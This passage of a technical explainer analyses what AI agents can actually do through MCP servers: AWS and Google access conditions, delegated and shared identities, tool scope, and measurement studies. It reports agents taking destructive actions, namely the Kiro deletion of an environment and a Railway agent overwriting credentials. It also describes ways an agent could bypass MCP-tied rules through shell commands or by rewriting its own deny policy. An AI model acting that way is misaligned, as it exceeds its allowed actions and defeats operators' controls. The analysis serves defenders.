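- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the name of that server, for example `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

One of AWS's sample policies denies requests to delete files and buckets when the first key is "true". If a developer's role has this policy and otherwise allows her to delete files, she can still delete them herself, but her agent cannot delete them through an AWS-managed server. The role's permissions therefore depend on the route, so a statement of A(c) is incomplete without it.

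AWS inserts the keys itself, and callers cannot forge them. MCP servers that a company installs and runs do not add them. AWS suggests changing the code of these servers to attach session tags, which are labels that a policy can test. The company then has to trust that nobody has altered the code. Requests that an agent sends from a command line, without an MCP server, do not carry the keys either.

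### One EKS rule in two versions

AWS explained the keys in a blog post, which AWS News' *Understanding IAM for Managed AWS MCP Servers* (2026) dates to 2 March 2026. The post includes an example with two statements, meant to allow EKS operations through the EKS server but not through the general AWS server. The first statement allows all EKS operations if `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` equals `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`. The second, labelled "DenyEKSOperationsViaOtherMCP", denies all EKS operations if the key does not equal that name.

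The March deny statement blocks developers who call EKS directly as well as other MCP servers, although its label suggests that it affects only the servers. Direct requests lack the key that the statement compares with `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, a missing key makes an ordinary condition false but a negated one, such as "does not equal", true.

A later AWS post repeats the example but adds a condition to the deny statement, requiring `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` to be "true". The denial now applies only when both conditions hold, so it does not apply to a direct request, for which the added condition is false.

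| Request for an EKS operation | March version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Through the EKS MCP server | Allowed | Allowed |
| Through the general AWS MCP server | Denied | Denied |
| Direct, from a developer or a deployment script | Denied | Not denied, but another policy must allow it |
| Through an MCP server that the company runs itself | Denied | Not denied, but another policy must allow it |

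The later version no longer denies direct requests, but its allow statement does not cover them because it still requires the name of the EKS server. A developer whose role has no other policy allowing EKS access is therefore blocked under both versions. If her role does have one, she can work normally under the later version, but the March version's deny statement overrides that policy. An administrator who copied the March deny statement into a service control policy would block all direct EKS work in the accounts it covers, including automated deployments that involve no agent.

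The March version suits an organization that wants nobody to operate EKS except through the EKS server, and an agent cannot avoid the rule by running a shell command. The later version does not restrict people, and for the same reason it does not restrict the agent's shell commands. An operator has to choose between them according to whom the rule should stop. The statement has the same label in both versions, so the label does not show whom the rule stops.

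AWS's descriptions of direct requests do not quite agree. Its reference page on context keys states that `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` returns "false" when a principal calls a service directly, but also that the key is included when an MCP server makes the request. The later post states that the key is absent from direct requests. The deny statement above works the same either way because it requires "true". However, suppose a rule allowed deletion only if the key was "false", to reserve deletion for people. If the key is absent from direct requests, that condition would never hold, and the rule would block people as well as agents.

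### A workshop rule that cannot match

A mistake with these keys can also leave a rule with no effect. AWS's *IAM Conditions*, an exercise from a workshop on the AWS MCP Server, teaches participants to stop an agent from deleting files or changing a bucket's access rules. As of 20 June 2026, its deny statement applied if `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` equalled "true".

That key holds the name of a server, so its value is never "true" and no request can satisfy the condition. On a request through the general AWS server, the value is `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`, so the condition is false. On a direct request the key is missing, which also makes the condition false because it isn't negated. According to the exercise, participants should expect an "access denied" error when they ask the agent to delete a test file, but any such error must come from something other than this rule.

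The workshop's automatic check would miss the problem, because it looks for a policy on the participant's role that contains either of the two keys, and the faulty policy contains one. Participants would see a tick on the dashboard while their agent could still delete anything the role allowed it to. Testing whether `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is "true" would fix the rule, as would comparing `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` with the server's actual name.

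Correcting the condition would leave a second weakness in the exercise. Participants ask the agent to create the policy and attach it to their role, and the exercise suggests having the agent write a new version if the policy already exists. An agent with permission to do that could presumably also write a version without the deny statement. The corrected rule would stop accidental deletions, but E would still include the permission to rewrite the rule and, through it, the deletions.

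### Old deny rules that no longer work

Some rules were correct when administrators wrote them but have since stopped working. AWS originally had separate permissions for using its general MCP server. A company could deny `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp` to keep a role from using the server, or deny `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool` to block the tools that make changes. In the March post, AWS announced that it would retire these permissions, so that only the service behind the MCP server would decide whether to allow a request, based on the caller's ordinary permissions.

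AWS now states in its troubleshooting guide that these actions "no longer have any effect" in allow or deny statements. A company that blocked the read-write tools in 2025 may still have the deny rule in its policies and describe agents as read-only in its documentation. If the developers' roles permit writing, agents can now write through the server. The identity and policies are the same, so comparing the company's records from before and after AWS's change would show no difference.

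The change to allow statements also widened access in some companies. AWS denies any action that no policy allows, so a role without permission for `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp` previously could not use the server. Now the role doesn't need that permission. If a company had blocked access only by not granting it, searching the company's policies for "aws-mcp" would find nothing.

As a replacement, AWS gives a deny statement that covers every operation when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is "true". The service that receives the forwarded request, not the MCP server, enforces this statement, so it presumably does not stop tools that make no such request, such as those that only search AWS's public documentation. The troubleshooting guide covers the general AWS MCP Server, and in March AWS told customers to check each server's documentation for whether it had adopted the new arrangement. An old rule for a different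 server may therefore still be in force.

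## Whose identity acts: the server's, the user's or another caller's

A cloud's access rules determine what each principal may do, so a reviewer can apply them only after identifying the principal behind a request. With MCP servers, this is often unclear. When an employee asks an agent for a file, the request may reach the storage service under the server's own account, the employee's account, or the account of a colleague who connected the server months earlier. Each account may have access to different files.

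Four arrangements are common:

| Arrangement | Identity the downstream service sees | Whose permissions apply | What the service's log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared server identity | The server's account, for every user | The server's | The server's account, but no user |
| Delegated access by token exchange | The user, acting through an application | Only what both the user and the application may do | The user, and usually the application |
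| The user's local credentials | The user | The user's | The user, often with no sign that an agent was involved |
| Stored authorization reused for later callers | Whoever authorized the server earlier | That person's | That person, even if somebody else made the request |

A product's name does not show which arrangement a company uses. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that operators of its Azure MCP Server 2.0 could either run it under a managed identity or exchange each user's token for one that carries the user's identity downstream.

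### One server identity for every user

The invoice server uses a shared identity, since all its requests reach the storage service as invoice-reader. In its guide to hosted MCP servers, Microsoft calls the check between the caller and the server "inbound" authentication and the check between the server and the service it calls "outbound" authentication.

A server can require each user to sign in personally and still access data under its own identity. MCP Dataverse's *Managed Identity* describes such a server for Dataverse, Microsoft's platform for business data. Each user signs in with a personal account from Entra, Microsoft's identity service. The server validates the sign-in, then calls Dataverse under its own managed identity, with that identity's permissions. Two employees with different rights in Dataverse therefore get the same access through the server, unless its code treats them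 differently.

Sometimes neither leg involves a user. Microsoft's *Deploy a self-hosted remote Azure MCP Server* provides a template that runs the server in a container and connects it to an agent in Foundry. The template sets up two separate permissions:

- The container's managed identity receives two roles on one storage account. Reader lets it view the account's properties, and Storage Blob Data Reader lets it read the files.
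- The Foundry project's managed identity receives an app role called `Mcp.Tools.ReadWrite.All`, which callers need in order to use the MCP server.

The storage service checks the container's two roles, which allow only reading. The Foundry project's identity has a role with "ReadWrite.All" in its name, but the storage service never checks it. A reviewer who looked up only the project's identity might therefore wrongly conclude that the agent can change files.

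How much the server can access also depends on which version of the template an operator chooses. In its companion guide for Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, Microsoft gives the server's managed identity the Reader role on the whole subscription.

A shared identity can make it hard to find out who asked for a file. The storage log records the container's identity for every request. In the Foundry deployment, the MCP server also receives only the project's identity, so its log does not show which employee made the request unless the agent passes that information along. An investigator would have to match the times in the storage log with records from the server and the chat application.

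A shared identity can still be a sensible choice. A report that runs every night has no user to act for, and a team whose members all have the same rights loses little by sharing an account. A shared identity also gives the reviewer only one set of permissions to check.

### When the program chooses its own identity

The template creates an identity for the server, but a program does not always use the identity created for it. Many developers leave the choice to a library. In Microsoft's Azure Identity library, `DefaultAzureCredential` tries credential sources in a fixed order and uses the first one that supplies a token. It tries environment variables first, then identities that Azure provides to hosted programs, and then sign-ins from developer tools such as the Azure command line. The same code can therefore run unchanged on a laptop and in the cloud.

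Suppose a developer tests the invoice server with a powerful account called deploy-admin and leaves its credentials in the container's environment variables. The credential search finds deploy-admin before invoice-reader, so the storage service applies deploy-admin's permissions. The invoice tool still works, so nobody has a reason to investigate. The design document still names invoice-reader, whose roles don't affect these requests.

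The search can also make a test misleading. On a laptop with no managed identity, it continues until it finds the developer's own sign-in. A successful test then shows that the developer can read the invoices, but not that invoice-reader can.

The search stops at the first source that supplies a token, even if that identity lacks the permissions the task needs. If deploy-admin could not read the invoices, the storage service would refuse the request, and the program would not try invoice-reader. An operator might respond by giving invoice-reader more roles, which would not fix the error but would leave an unused account with more access.

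### Delegated and app-only access

Programs use Microsoft Graph to reach files, mail and other data in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of access. In delegated access, an application acts for a signed-in user and cannot reach anything the user could not. In app-only access, the application acts under its own identity, with no signed-in user, and can reach all the data its permission covers.

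Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* defines the effective permission under delegated access as the intersection of what the user may do and what the application may do. If G is the set of operations granted to the application and U is the set of operations the user may perform, then:

- Delegated access: A(c) = G ∩ U
- App-only access: A(c) = G

Suppose a company has 10,000 files in its tenant (its own area of Microsoft's cloud). An employee can read 40 of them, and an administrator has granted an application permission to read them all. Under delegated access, the application can read only those 40 files for her, because both she and the application must have permission to read a file. Under app-only access, it can read all 10,000, no matter who typed the request.

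The intersection also limits the user. If the employee may edit 15 of her 40 files, the application cannot edit them for her, because its grant covers only reading. In Microsoft's example, an application may update every profile in a tenant, but a person using it still can't update other people's profiles without the right to do so.

The 40 files may include some that the employee has forgotten. According to Microsoft, a user can have access to files shared with her directly or through a team or group. Delegated access keeps the application within the employee's permissions, but it does not narrow permissions that were already too broad.

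Delegated and application permissions can have the same name. Microsoft gives the example of `Files.Read.All`. A design document that lists only this name doesn't show whether the agent can read 40 files or 10,000. Microsoft's directory records the difference. Consent to a delegated permission creates an `oAuth2PermissionGrant`, while consent to an application permission creates an `appRoleAssignment`. Only an administrator can consent to an application permission, but users can often approve delegated access to their own data.

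If an application holds both delegated and application permissions, its effective permission is the union of the two, so it can read all 10,000 files. Users may see only the delegated permission when they sign in, but that permission does not restrict what the application does under its own identity. App-only access can also exceed the Graph permission, because Microsoft lets an application gain access through role assignments or by owning a resource.

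A server that keeps several users' delegated tokens can reach everything that any of those users can reach. Suppose a second employee can read 60 files, including 25 of the 40 that the first employee can read. A server with both users' tokens can read 75 files (40 + 60 − 25), although each request is limited to one user's files. A server that stores tokens for everyone in a company could come close to app-only access without holding any application permissions.

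### How a server exchanges a token

A server cannot simply claim to act for a user. In Microsoft's "on-behalf-of" flow, it has to obtain a new token:

1. The client sends the MCP server a token that identifies the employee and has the MCP server as its audience.
2. The MCP server sends that token to the authorization server, proves its own identity, and asks for a token for the downstream service.
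3. The authorization server checks that the first token was meant for this MCP server and that the employee or an administrator has consented to the delegated access.
4. It issues a second token, which still identifies the employee but has the downstream service as its audience.
5. The downstream service receives the second token and applies the employee's permissions.

The log can then record both the employee and the application that acted for her. Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Previews Cloud-Hosted Foundry MCP Server for AI Agent Development* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Foundry server supports this flow, and that administrators can use Azure Policy to control how it obtains tokens.

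Some servers use the employee's identity to check access themselves. In February, Microsoft (2026) described a customer's MCP server that had to call Microsoft Graph on behalf of users. Access to documents depended on checking each user's ID against the documents' access lists. Such a check can give every user the right documents, but if a server reads the documents under its own broad identity and relies on its own code for the check, an error in that code can expose every document the server can read. With token exchange, the downstream service would still refuse a request that exceeded the user's permissions.

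Token exchange can also make requests easier to trace. In a sample project Microsoft (2026) introduced in May, gateways exchange tokens and keep audit logs, so an operator can record who made a request even when several programs handle it. But the downstream service still needs its own rules for what each user may see.

### The confused deputy

The main danger of a shared identity is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's Fortran compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing data.

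The compiler used the user's authority to write the user's output and its own authority to write the statistics. When the compiler opened the billing file, the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write there, and the compiler had no way to specify that it was acting for the user. Hardy proposed using "capabilities", which are references to a file that also carry permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and could not have supplied one for the billing file.

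The same mistake can happen with an MCP server that has a shared identity. Suppose the invoice tool accepts any file name, and invoice-reader can read the whole storage account. An employee who has no right to see the payroll file asks for it by name. The storage service checks invoice-reader's permissions and returns the file. She does not need to bypass any security check and may not know that the file is confidential.

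A delegated token solves much of this problem because the request carries the employee's own authority. It is less precise than Hardy's capabilities, though, because it may cover everything the employee can read, while a capability covers one file.

The MCP specification forbids the MCP server from forwarding the employee's original token to the storage service, for three main reasons. First, the token's audience is the MCP server, so the storage service ought to reject it. If services accepted tokens meant for other services, any program that received an employee's token could use it wherever she had access. Second, a server that forwards tokens without checking them can pass on tokens that were never meant for it, and the downstream service may accept them because they come from a server it recognizes. Third, according to MCP's security guidance, the downstream log may appear to show a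 request from somebody else rather than from the server that sent it.

The ban on forwarding tokens does not prevent the leak in the payroll example. That server uses a separate credential instead of forwarding the employee's token, as the specification requires, and still gives her a file she should not see. To prevent this, the server has to exchange her token, check her rights itself, or run under an identity that can't read the payroll file.

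MCP's guidance also covers a confused deputy problem involving consent. An MCP server may use a single registration with an upstream service for many clients. Once a user has approved that registration, the upstream service may skip its consent screen for later requests, even from a client the user has never seen. The MCP server must therefore get the user's consent for each new client.

### A user's own credentials, and the Kiro outage

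An agent on a developer's computer often uses the credentials already there, such as a command-line sign-in or a saved cloud profile. The downstream service treats the agent's requests as the developer's and applies her permissions, so if she can delete a production database, the agent can too. This can resemble delegated access, but there may be no narrow application grant to limit what the agent can do.

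The log usually doesn't show whether the developer or her agent acted, either. AWS's context keys make it possible to tell them apart for requests that pass through AWS's managed MCP servers, but not for commands that the agent runs directly.

An AWS outage in December 2025 involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, shows why this matters, although people disagree about the cause. The Financial Times reported the outage on 19 February 2026, and TechTarget dates Amazon's response to the next day.

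According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed the tool, Kiro, to make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". They said the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon employees told the newspaper that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval.

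Amazon confirms the outage but attributes it to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not to AI. It says the same problem, a misconfigured role, could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage* said that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro by default asks for authorization before acting. Amazon says the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

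The two accounts are largely compatible on permissions. Both suggest that the agent could act with an engineer's access, and Amazon says this access was broader than expected. They differ on whether the agent's decision was also a cause. Amazon is right that any program using the same role could have done the same damage. But an engineer with that role might never have chosen to delete the environment, and Amazon's published statement does not address whether Kiro made that choice.

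Neither account includes the role's policies, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its access was unnecessary. Amazon has since required peer review for production access. This makes one person's mistake less likely to reach production, but it does not necessarily remove any of the role's permissions.

### Authorization left over from an earlier caller

A server can also keep using an authorization after the person who gave it has finished her work. Suppose a finance manager signs in once to connect an MCP server to the company's files, and the server saves her token. Later an intern calls the same server. If the server does not check who is calling, it uses the manager's token again. The file service handles the request as the manager's, applies her permissions and records her name. If she can read 2,500 files and the intern only 40, the intern can now read all 2,500 through the server.

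This differs from a shared server identity because nobody chose the manager's account for everyone to use. If her access grows when she is promoted, the intern's access through the server will grow too.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call this problem "caller identity confusion". They attribute it to the way developers build servers, not to a flaw in the MCP specification. To measure it, they collected the code of 6,137 open-source servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their analysis tool traces each code path from a tool call to a sensitive operation, such as reading a file or running a command, and checks whether the server authorizes that particular call. When the code alone did not settle this, they ran the server on their own machines and observed whether the call succeeded.

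They classified 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. Their breakdown by category also lists 2,554 secure servers, which leaves 737 in neither group. Of the 5,400 servers with a clear result, about 52.7% were classified as insecure.

| What the server does | Number of servers |
|---|---|
| Authorizes each call correctly | 2,554 |
| Makes no authorization check | 1,279 |
| Checks once, stores the result and reuses it | 242 |
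| Checks while running, but relies on remembered state or partial checks | 1,639 |

The three insecure groups add up to more than 2,846, presumably because one server can contain several kinds of tool. Only 242 servers, about 4.5% of those with a result, clearly match the example of the manager and the intern. Some servers in the other groups may also reuse an earlier person's authorization, but the headline figure also covers other problems.

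The figure also does not measure how many servers a stranger could misuse. Huang and colleagues did not test live deployments; they connected to servers through a proxy that handled local and remote ones alike. A local server that a client starts as a subprocess may have no other callers, so it may not need to tell callers apart. A call that succeeded in the tests might therefore be impossible for anyone else to make in normal use.

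In the researchers' own evaluation, the analysis tool detected 92.3% of authorization cases in Python and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript, with false positive rates below 5%.

Even among classified servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, only 34.8% counted as secure. The researchers separately examined 87 popular MCP-related projects and found 8 with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server. Weak checks on callers thus seem much more common than confirmed flaws of that severity.

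The researchers also found servers for Slack and for AWS cost data that authenticate once at startup and use the same privileged credentials for every later call. Because the credentials are valid, the outside service cannot distinguish misuse from normal activity, so its log is of little help even to someone who already suspects a problem.

### Who can call a remote server

Reused authorization is most dangerous when strangers can reach the server. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, studied servers on the public internet. They found 28,715 candidates using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices. They sent each candidate an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that responded correctly.

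| Authentication on the client-to-server leg | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Many of the servers in the first row may have nothing to protect. The researchers examined a random selection and found that most were tests or demonstrations without apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, exposed by mistake, and anyone on the internet could use the server's permissions to query more than 5,000 records.

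A fixed key is better than no authentication, but it may not identify a person. If ten employees use the same key, the server cannot tell them apart or apply different permissions to each without further information.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the OAuth servers in more detail. All 119 that they could test had at least one flaw. They reported 325 flaws in total, although their counts for the individual flaws add up to 335. The most common flaw, found in 114 servers, let anyone register a new client and have authorization codes sent to an address of their choice. An attacker who persuades a user to approve such a client can receive the code and use it to take over the user's session.

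The result for these 119 servers probably does not apply to all 2,428. The researchers selected only servers that allow clients to register automatically, which is where the most common flaw occurs. This left 1,118, from which they removed duplicates, servers that needed no authentication and servers they could not test. The servers they could not test included 316 protected by strict enterprise access controls, which may well have been more secure than the rest. The search engines would also have missed many servers on private networks.

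The study measures who can get into an MCP server, not what the server can do afterwards. The two are connected because 81 of the 119 servers also obtain authorization from another service, such as an outside platform where the user has an account. An attacker who takes over a user's session on one of these servers may also gain the access the user gave it to that account. The researchers did not test this on real users' accounts, so the study does not show how much data or control an attacker would have gained.

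## Which operations a tool can carry out

A tool called `read_invoice` may do more than read invoices, because a developer chose the name and nothing forces the tool's behaviour to match it. Effective permission depends on T(c), the operations and resources that an MCP server's tools can express with a given credential. To find T(c), a reviewer who knows which account the server uses still has to check what its tools can do.

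| What the reviewer examines | What it shows for `read_invoice` |
|---|---|
| Name and description | "Reads an invoice" |
| Input schema (the arguments the tool accepts) | One field, `file`, which may contain any text |
| Calls the code makes | Reads the named file, then adds a line to a log in the same storage account |
| Operations the credential permits | Read and write every file in the storage account |

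The model sees only the first two rows. As in the payroll example, the tool would fetch any file it was asked for. The code also writes to a log, which the description doesn't mention. The credential permits overwriting the invoices, but the code never sends a request to do so. The effective permission covers only what the code does and the credential allows, which is reading any file in the account and writing to the log.

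### Descriptions and schemas as evidence

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that each tool has a unique name and metadata describing its schema. In a sample of 1,856 tools, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that every tool had a name, a description and an input schema, but only 7% of the tool descriptions and 1.83% of the descriptions of individual parameters, such as `file`, contained any security guidance. Because this guidance is so rare, a reviewer learns little from the absence of a warning.

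Tool descriptions can also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises developers to disclose any changes a tool makes and any data it sends elsewhere, and to claim only functions they have implemented. Until developers do this reliably, a reviewer has to read the code or observe what the tool does.

A correct list of tools can also go out of date. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, points out that the agent's application gets the list from the server itself and typically offers every tool on it to the model. If the server's operator later adds a tool, the agent may be able to use it without anyone's approval. A server can also change a tool's schema after the application has read it. Metere has a commercial interest in the problem because he works for a company whose product restricts agents to approved tools, but the problem follows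 from how applications discover tools.

### One tool for 15,000 operations

An MCP server with few tools can still carry out many operations. According to AWS, the `call_aws` tool in its general AWS MCP Server can run any of more than 15,000 API operations with the user's existing credentials. Another tool, `run_script`, runs a short Python program with the same permissions. The other tools AWS describes are for searching and reading its documentation. AWS kept the tool list short so that the definitions would take up less of the model's input.

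For `call_aws`, T(c) covers almost everything that AWS offers, so the overlap A(c) ∩ T(c) is nearly the same as A(c), and the role largely determines what the agent can do. If a developer connects the server with a role that can only read one storage bucket, the agent can only read that bucket, but with an administrator's role it can use the same tool to delete the company's databases.

T(c) also grows over time, because AWS plans to support new API operations within days of launching them. If a policy allows every operation in a service, the agent may then be able to do new things without anyone editing the policy or the tool list.

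The script tool runs in a sandbox with no network access of its own, and it can't reach the developer's files or shell. These limits protect her computer but not her AWS account, because the script can still make a series of AWS API calls with her permissions. AWS presents this as an advantage because the agent can combine several calls in one step, but a person who approves one use of `run_script` may be approving many operations at once.

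### Google Cloud's two checks

A tool list can also make an agent look more powerful than it is. Google Cloud's own MCP servers may list tools whose calls would fail, because the caller needs permission for both the tool and the service behind it. Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* gives the example of a request for the details of a dataset in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service:

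| `mcp.tools.call` (use MCP tools) | `bigquery.datasets.get` (view a dataset's details) | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Passes both checks |
| Yes | No | Fails |
| No | Yes | Fails |

The first permission comes with the MCP Tool User role, which by default covers the tools on every MCP server enabled in the project. An administrator can attach a condition to narrow it. One of Google's examples lets a user call only `list_instances`, which lists virtual machines. Google's allow policies are additive, so the condition has no effect if the user also belongs to a group that holds the role without a condition.

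An administrator can use a deny policy to take tools away from someone who already has the role. A deny policy can test the service, the tool's name, the application making the call, and whether the tool is read-only. Allow policies can test only the service and the tool's name.

Google's sample rule for blocking write tools denies a call if the property `tool.isReadOnly` is false. It treats a missing property as false, so it also blocks unlabelled tools. An administrator who blocks tools by name has to be more careful, because a rule against `delete_table` would not stop another tool from deleting a table if that tool accepts database commands as text.

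Google Cloud enforces the tool properties only when it checks `mcp.tools.call`, and an administrator can't combine them with other permissions in a deny policy, so someone who loses access to every write tool still keeps any BigQuery roles that allow writing. The properties also don't work for Google's Resource Manager MCP server, and Google's access rules don't control other companies' MCP servers.

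### Read-only and destructive hints

MCP tools can carry labels called annotations, two of which concern changes. `readOnlyHint` indicates whether a tool leaves its environment unmodified. For a tool that does modify something, `destructiveHint` indicates whether the change may destroy what was there or only adds to it. If a developer sets neither, the application should assume that the tool can make destructive changes.

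An application can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. It might run a read-only tool immediately and show a warning before a destructive one. In a March post on annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) warned against relying on them for more than this, because a server can set `readOnlyHint` to true and delete files anyway, and applications differ in how strictly they follow the cautious defaults. The post recommends network controls or sandboxing wherever an operator needs a guarantee. Model Context Protocol's software documentation, *Class ToolAnnotations*, tells developers never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

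Google's rule on read-only tools is stronger than an ordinary hint because Google's access system can refuse a tool call. Google also runs the tools it labels. The rule still depends on Google labelling each tool correctly.

Even an accurate annotation describes the tool's behavior rather than the permissions of its credential. A tool with `readOnlyHint` set to true may use an account that can write, and the service may refuse every request from a tool marked destructive.

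*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a July 2026 census of 98,291 tools on 4,838 remote servers in the official MCP registry. Developers had set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of the tools, but most of those tools were also marked read-only, which makes `destructiveHint` meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and just 3.1% were declared destructive.

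The share of destructive tools may be higher than 3.1%, because the census records what developers declared and the researchers called none of the tools. MCP's defaults also treat a tool with no annotations as destructive. Tools marked read-only that nevertheless carry a `destructiveHint` make up 52.8% of the full sample, but excluding one publisher lowers that to 26.0%.

### "Read-only" and "no delete"

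Design documents often limit an agent with a phrase such as "read-only access" or "cannot delete". Neither phrase is precise enough to check.

"Read-only" may describe the tool, the credential or both. Some products don't offer a read-only credential. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) explains that anyone with a connection string for Prisma Postgres, a hosted database, can read and write the whole database, because Prisma offers no way to restrict the credential. A company could still build a reporting tool that sends only read queries. The agent would then be limited to reading as long as the tool's code worked as intended and the agent had no other way to use the connection string.

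Blocking delete operations does not always prevent data loss, because other operations can also remove data. AWS's sample rule against deletion through its managed MCP servers blocks only `DeleteObject` and `DeleteBucket`. The rest of that policy allows only reading and listing files, so an agent with no other permissions could not destroy anything. But a developer's role often has other policies. If one lets the agent write files, the agent can replace an invoice with an empty file of the same name. If another lets the agent change the bucket's retention settings, it can set every file to expire after a day, and the storage service will then delete them.

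| Operation | Is it called "delete"? | Does it destroy data? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a file where the service keeps no earlier versions | No | Yes |
| Replace a file where the service keeps earlier versions | No | Not while the earlier version remains |
| Shorten the retention period | No | Yes, when the new period ends |
| Delete a file that can be restored for 48 hours | Yes | Only if nobody restores it in time |

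In *Incident Report*, an unconfirmed post on the support forum of the cloud hosting company Railway, murphycrews writes that Railway's own agent wrongly concluded that a service had no storage bucket. The agent reportedly created a new bucket, overwrote the credentials for the old one, and then asked the user to supply the originals. A rule against deletion would not have prevented any of these actions.

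A reviewer can avoid the problem by specifying which effects are forbidden instead of which operations. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of confirmation for risky tools, counts a tool as destructive if it has an effect outside the conversation that is hard to undo. This definition covers deleting, overwriting, sending messages, making payments and running arbitrary commands.

A claim that a server "asks before deleting" needs checking. The same study has a category for servers that ask the user to confirm through MCP but go ahead if the application can't display the question, so the safeguard works only in applications that can display it.

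### A second route to the same service

Rules about tools apply only to requests that go through those tools. Many coding agents can also run shell commands, which can call a cloud service directly. AWS states that rules tied to its managed MCP servers do not apply to these direct calls, because the calls lack the servers' context keys. It also states that limits on the underlying role still apply. If the role has no permission to delete files in the cloud service, the agent can't delete them through a tool or a shell command.

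Google's rules on MCP tools presumably have the same gap, since they govern only the permission to call a tool.

The definition of E covers this if the reviewer works out each route separately. Take a role that allows reading and deleting, with a rule that denies deletion through MCP:

- Through the MCP server: {read, delete} − {delete} = {read}
- Through the shell: {read, delete}
- Both together: E = {read} ∪ {read, delete} = {read, delete}

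The rule removes nothing from E. It may still prevent accidents, because an agent that normally works through the MCP server will have its request refused before it tries anything else. To remove deletion from E, an administrator would have to remove the permission from the role or close the second route. AWS suggests restricting general-purpose tools such as the shell for agents that are meant to work only through MCP.

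AWS also advises companies to assume that an agent could use any permission it has. On its own, this assumption would overestimate what an agent with a few narrow tools can do, and AWS's example includes the condition that the agent has a tool that can call the operation. But a reviewer who treats narrow tools as a limit on what the agent can do has to be sure that the code enforces that limit.

### File access beyond the declared purpose

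An October 2026 study tested which file operations a tool can carry out on a user's computer. When an application starts a local MCP server, the server normally runs with the user's permissions and can open any file she can. The application may ask her to approve a tool call, but her approval does not confine the server to particular folders. A tool meant for one project folder could therefore return a password file from another folder.

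In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for tools with this weakness. (They are a different group from the researchers who studied caller identity confusion.) They asked whether someone who influenced a tool's arguments, for example through a web page the agent reads, could make the tool return files outside its proper scope.

That scope is seldom written down, so the researchers had to infer it. They gave a language model the server's launch settings, the fields in the tool's schema that accept file paths, and the tool's description. The model drafted a list of folders the tool should be able to use. The researchers' system then added files that the server's code needed to run.

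They planted a fake credential outside the permitted folders and ran three tests on each candidate:

1. Without any restriction, they called the tool with arguments that pointed to the fake credential, to see whether the tool returned it.
2. They confined the server to the permitted folders and made a legitimate call, which had to succeed.
3. They kept the restriction and repeated the first call, which now had to fail to return the credential.

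The sample narrowed considerably along the way:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Servers catalogued from nine registries | 21,097 |
| Local open-source servers that reached the measurement stage | 7,222 |
| Servers the researchers could start and classify | 4,806 |
| Classified servers with signs of file access but no "file system" label | 787 |
| Cases that passed all three tests | 150 |

The researchers describe the figure of 787 servers, 16.4% of those classified, as a coarse screening signal. It is not a count of vulnerable servers, because many programs have good reasons to save files. The 150 confirmed cases are much better evidence, but each is a tool tested against one inferred policy, so a single server can account for several. They also don't give a rate for MCP servers in general, because the researchers tested only candidates that their earlier screening had selected. The tests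 began with the tool call, so they do not show how often an agent could be persuaded to make it.

In 136 of the 150 cases, the tool returned the exact text of the fake credential. In the other 14, the evidence was something else, such as a change in the response or a file the tool had written. These tools could almost certainly reach the planted files.

It is less certain whether they should have been able to, because Huang and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the inferred policies. If a policy was too strict, the study could count legitimate access as a violation, and if it was too generous, the study could miss a real one. The second and third tests show only that the policy allows one legitimate call and blocks the planted file. A policy can do both and still differ from what the developer intended.

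The strongest cases are the 38 in which the researchers bypassed a file-access check in the code. A developer who writes such a check evidently meant to restrict the tool. For the other 112, the intended limit has to be inferred from other evidence. The researchers regard launch settings and documented workspace folders as strong evidence, and a tool's name as weak evidence.

The researchers reported 13 findings to developers. Two concern Anthropic's Git MCP server, which lets agents work with code repositories, and both are now listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In one, a tool for adding files to a repository accepted files from outside it, and another tool could then display their contents. The researchers credit someone else with first reporting the other. Anthropic has fixed both. The remaining findings were still waiting for fixes or catalogue entries when the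 study ended.

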